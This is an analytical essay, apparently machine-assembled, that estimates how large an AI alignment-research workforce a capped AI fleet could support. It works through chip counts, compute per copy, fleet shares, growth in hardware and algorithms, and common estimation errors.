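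In a public project the government would run the capped model and set alignment's share in its own budget, with no need to turn away customers. It could buy the chips, rent them, or require companies to hand over some of theirs. The choice matters because prices could rise. A levy of 2 per cent on Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026 would raise about $920 million a year, enough to run about 4,800 copies day and night at $22 an hour. If the government had to pay a market price of $150 an hour for human-level workers, it could run only about 700. Reserving 2 per cent of the chips would provide the same number of copies at any market price, and more as each copy came to need fewer chips.

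## A worked estimate for a cap lasting several years

OpenAI's fleet in autumn 2025 now has a value for every quantity in the formula. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that ran models, 44 per cent of the fleet, could do the work of 7 million people working eight-hour days. If the company ran models on every chip, the figure would be

7 million ÷ 0.44 ≈ 16 million workers.

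Suppose the company used 5 per cent of the fleet to run AI researchers, in line with the 4 to 6 per cent that Dean budgeted for 2026 and 2027, and alignment got 3 to 5 per cent of them:

16 million × 0.05 = 800,000 AI researchers

800,000 × 0.03 to 0.05 = 24,000 to 40,000 on alignment.

These alignment researchers would run on 1,650 to 2,750 H100-equivalents, about 0.2 per cent of the fleet. If each copy needed about 4 H100-equivalents, as the brain estimate implies, the same chips would run 400 to 660 copies. Because those copies work day and night, they would do the work of 1,200 to 2,000 people.

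A rule reserving 20 per cent of the fleet for alignment would change the result far more. It would give alignment 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3.2 million workers at Epoch AI's median rate. At the brain rate, the same hardware would run 53,000 copies, doing the work of about 160,000 people.

### Compared with the people who do alignment research now

The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff between them. The post estimates each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and describes the numbers as intuitive guesses. The list covers teams that work on safety full time, so it misses people at AI companies who do some safety research alongside other work.

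One reader noticed that each new version of the list had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which is a similar order of magnitude.

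The table compares the AI workforce with 600 people and adds a third rate, the 1.3 H100-equivalents per copy implied by the price of the agents in Anthropic's August study. All counts are in eight-hour working days.

| H100-equivalents per copy | Alignment gets 3–5% of AI researchers | Multiple of the human field | Alignment gets 20% of the fleet | Multiple of the human field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
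| 0.2 (Epoch AI's median) | 24,000–40,000 | 40–67 | 3.2 million | 5,300 |
| 1.3 (August 2026 agents) | 3,800–6,300 | 6–11 | 510,000 | 850 |
| 4.1 (brain) | 1,200–2,000 | 2–3 | 160,000 | 270 |

If the human field is twice as large as estimated from the list, every multiple falls by half. The AI workforce would then be about as large as the human one for the brain rate with ordinary shares, and larger in every other case.

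The middle row is probably the most realistic for research like today's, and a separate estimate supports it. In METR's tests of software tasks, work that took people 13 hours cost about $80 in API use, according to caseymilkweed's *Compute as People*. That is about $6 for an hour of expert labour, which buys half an H100-hour at the price Amazon's cloud charged, or two at $3 per chip-hour.

Including experiments narrows the gap between the two rows. If each hour of research also uses 0.75 GPU-hours of experiments, as in the August study, and the experiments share the same chips, the first row falls from 24,000–40,000 to 5,200–8,700, while the second falls only from 3,800–6,300 to 2,400–4,000. Once copies take little compute to run, the compute needed for experiments limits the workforce more than the compute needed for the copies.

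### Adding up the years

If the alignment workforce starts at *N* and multiplies by *m* each year, it reaches *N* × *m*ᵗ after *t* years. Adding this up over a cap of *T* years gives the total in researcher-years:

*N* × (*m*ᵀ − 1) ÷ ln *m*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the workforce doesn't grow, *m* is 1 and the total is simply *N* × *T*. A three-year cap therefore gives 3*N* with a constant workforce. If the workforce triples every year, the total is (27 − 1) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 24*N*.

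| Starting workforce | *N* | Three years, *m* = 1 | Three years, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median, 3–5% of AI researchers | 24,000–40,000 | 72,000–120,000 | 570,000–950,000 |
| August 2026 agents, 3–5% | 3,800–6,300 | 11,000–19,000 | 90,000–150,000 |
| Brain, 3–5% | 1,200–2,000 | 3,600–6,000 | 28,000–47,000 |
| Epoch AI's median, 20% of the fleet | 3.2 million | 9.6 million | 76 million |

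The number of human alignment researchers has been growing by about 21 per cent a year. If that growth continues, a field that starts with 600 people will supply about 2,400 researcher-years over the same three years.

When the workforce triples every year, the third year supplies 69 per cent of the labour, and half of the total arrives in the last seven months. If the treaty collapsed after two years, only 7*N* would have been done, less than a third of the expected total. People would also have to choose the main lines of research while the workforce was still small, because a long chain of dependent steps couldn't be finished in time if it began in the final months.

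Supervision would also get harder. At Epoch AI's median rate, there would initially be 40 to 67 AI researchers for each human alignment researcher. If the number of AI researchers tripled each year and the number of humans grew by 21 per cent a year, that ratio would reach 600 to 1,000 after three years.

### How fast chips could multiply

The growth rate *m* combines growth in the number of chips, in the number of copies each chip can run, and in alignment's share of the fleet. If that share is fixed, only the first two matter.

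Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the growth rate of the total stock will approach it. Leading companies' computing power may grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts growth in computing spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

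New chips also run models better than their computing power alone suggests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with a fixed model, the open-weight Kimi K2.6. The estimate is useful for a cap because only the hardware changes. Computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, while world capacity for the fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold. A later measure, based on an index of how well each chip runs models, found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

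That pace is unlikely to last through a long cap. Dean expected AI chip production to run short of advanced silicon wafers after 2027, which would slow growth in the chip area manufactured from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. With chips still improving by 1.35 times a year, annual output would grow about 1.7 times a year. Dean projected 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, with 60 million of them made that year. If no chips wear out, the world would then have about 200 million a year later, 370 million after two years and 660 million after three. The total would grow by an average of about 1.9 times a year, and a three-year cap would give 9*N*.

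Memory could limit production sooner. It now makes up nearly two thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and only a few companies make fast memory. Research agents depend on it most because they keep long records. Epoch AI calculates that the same chips produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request has 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million when each has 128,000.

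Electricity is the other physical limit. According to Firstpost, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the current amount, and warns that slow grid connections can delay projects. Doubling in four or five years means growth of only 15 to 19 per cent a year. By Dean's figures, the chips of 2027–28 do 1.8 times as much computing per watt as those of 2023–24, or 16 per cent more each year. If AI got only its current share of data centres' power, its computing power would grow about 35 per cent a year. AI will probably take a larger share, so this is closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

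### Falling prices and what they say about running costs

Better algorithms can also let each chip run more copies. Most of the evidence on how quickly this happens comes from prices, and the published figures disagree.

Epoch AI found that the token price of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A more recent Epoch AI estimate, based on the cost of completing tasks, is that it has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) attributes this estimate to Emberson and Roodman.

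*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall. Among models that gave the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The paper calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on the whole benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, so writing more tokens raised a model's cost.

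Only part of that fall would let a capped company run more copies. Some of it came from competition, which reduces a seller's profit without changing how many chips a copy needs, and some came from cheaper hardware, which is already counted in the growth in chips. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for competition by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can run and sell, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall by a factor of about 3 each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is the most useful figure for *m*.

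The gain may be larger at first. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. A human-level model would be at the top of the range when the cap began, and its cost would presumably fall more slowly in later years.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Redwood Research argues that such increases come from models completing longer tasks, not from AI labour becoming more expensive relative to people. For the longest tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, they cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would, and that ratio has not risen. For someone paid $150 an hour, 3 per cent is $4.50, close to the $4 in Anthropic's August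 study.

Zhu's results give the least support for fast growth. He matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent) between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the same money buys about 1.7 times as many tokens each year. All the decline came in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026.

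Completed tasks matter more here than tokens, and for these Zhu writes that the data "do not establish a quality-adjusted decline". This is weak evidence that costs stayed flat, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to every earlier month, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest at their level. Zhu accepts that his data cannot be used to test their figure.

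The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest models that reach a given level, while Zhu's main index covers the whole range of models on sale. A company under a cap would run the cheapest model that was good enough, so the first approach is more relevant.

But Zhu also found that the price of any one model fell only about 7 per cent a year, and that the whole quality-adjusted decline came from new models entering the market. If a cap stopped companies from training new models, past price declines would be a poor guide to how much they could cut costs. A seller's costs can fall while its list price stays the same, so 7 per cent may understate the savings on an existing model.

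### Why a cap might restrict efficiency research

A government might restrict efficiency research under a cap partly because copies that need less computing power leave more for longer reasoning. Another reason is that efficiency research often needs new training runs. Epoch AI describes two common methods, overtraining and distillation. Overtraining means training a smaller model for longer so that it performs as well as a larger one trained for less time. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Both use extra computing power in training to reduce the amount needed to run the model.

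Epoch AI expresses the trade as

output ∝ *I* × *T*ᶜ

where *I* is the computing power used to run the model, *T* here is the computing power used to train it, and *c* is about 1, with much uncertainty. Ten times as much training would then let the same chips produce about ten times the output. In practice the trade works over only a few orders of magnitude. A limit on training compute would close this route, and the number of copies would grow only in proportion to the chips running them.

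An inspector would also struggle to tell whether a run was meant to produce a cheaper model or a more capable one, because the same run could do either. A smaller model that matched the original's ability might behave differently, so it would need new safety tests. And methods that make a human-level model cheap would be valuable to anyone who had not signed the agreement.

Some speedups leave the model unchanged. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, which generates text faster. Epoch AI estimates an overall gain of 1.6 to 2 times, but most large providers probably use the method already. Better software for running models could still help, though Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 real tests and found that chips achieved about 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth, so even perfect software could improve on that by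 a factor of little more than 3. That would be the total gain over the whole cap, whereas algorithmic progress has been delivering about as much every year.

The terms of the cap therefore largely determine *m*.

| What the cap permits | *m* | Researcher-years over three years |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips or cheaper models | 1 | 3*N* |
| New chips, with Dean's limits on production after 2027 | 1.9 | 9*N* |
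| New chips at the recent pace | 3.4 | 31*N* |
| New chips with Dean's limits, plus efficiency research at 3 times a year | 5.7 | 106*N* |

These rates should not be extended far, because at *m* = 3 a ten-year cap would end with a workforce 59,000 times as large as at the start, which chip supply could not support. For a long cap, it is better to estimate the number of chips in each year, multiply by the number of copies each chip can run, and add up the yearly totals.

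### Which inputs move the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Range | Largest result ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per copy | Epoch AI's 90 per cent range, 400,000 to 300 million workers | 750 |
| Alignment's share of the fleet | 0.15% to 20% | 130 |
| Yearly growth, for a three-year cap | *m* from 1 to 5.7 | 35 |
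| Experiments on the same chips | 0 to 6 GPU-hours per hour of research | 31 |
| Length of the cap, with a constant workforce | 1 to 10 years | 10 |
| Whose chips | OpenAI's fleet or the world's running stock, end of 2025 | 9 |
| Hours worked | 40 or 168 hours a week | 4.2 |
| Size of OpenAI's fleet | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |

Which assumptions matter most depends on the case. Over ten years, raising *m* from 1 to 1.9 changes the total by a factor of about 95, more than the choice of chips or the hours worked. Experiments matter much less if each copy takes a lot of compute to run. At the brain rate, 6 GPU-hours of experiments would cut the workforce by a factor of 2.5 rather than 31.

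The largest uncertainty is how much computing power each copy needs. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by publishing how many tokens and chips AI systems use on real research, but they won't know the figure for a human-level model until one exists. The next largest is the share of the fleet that works on alignment, which is mostly a decision. Raising that share from 0.2 to 20 per cent would make up for each copy needing 100 times as much computing power as expected. No plausible improvement in the estimate of OpenAI's chips would change the estimated number of researchers as much.

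The share of the fleet that runs AI researchers may already be changing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, measured at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. If that spending started at 5 per cent of the fleet's computing power and kept doubling, it would use the whole fleet in less than five months, so the growth has to slow soon. The 5 per cent figure is an assumption from a 2025 forecast, and is one of the first to check against new data.

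### Common mistakes and how to recognise them

Most errors in these estimates leave a recognisable trace in the result.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the number of copies by their speed without reducing the number | The copies write more tokens than the chips can produce, which for OpenAI's whole fleet in autumn 2025 was about 44 trillion a day |
| Counting nights twice | The answer is 3 or 4.2 times too high. In the example, 24,000–40,000 becomes 72,000–120,000 |
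| Comparing copies that run all day with eight-hour workers | At the brain rate, alignment seems to get 400–660 researchers instead of 1,200–2,000 |
| Applying the shares to the 7 million workers on inference chips instead of the 16 million on the whole fleet | Alignment gets 10,500–17,500 researchers, less than half the right number |
| Reversing the correction for extra tokens | The workforce grows when the model needs more tokens to do the same job |
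| Treating effective compute as physical chips | The estimate needs far more H100-equivalents than manufacturers have sold |
| Counting cheaper hardware both as more chips and as lower prices | Growth becomes implausibly fast. Multiplying 3.4 by a price fall of 13 times gives *m* = 44 |
| Multiplying the final workforce by the length of the cap | At *m* = 3 over three years, the total is 81*N* instead of 24*N* |
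| Leaving out experiments | The plan has no chips on which the researchers can test their ideas |
| Treating a copy as a complete employee | The estimate assigns workers to jobs that no available model can do |

The last mistake is to count copies of a model that can't do the whole job, and it is the hardest to see because the arithmetic can be correct. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although those two had the highest scores on its capabilities index. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of either model on 5 per cent of its chips and still need people for much of the job.
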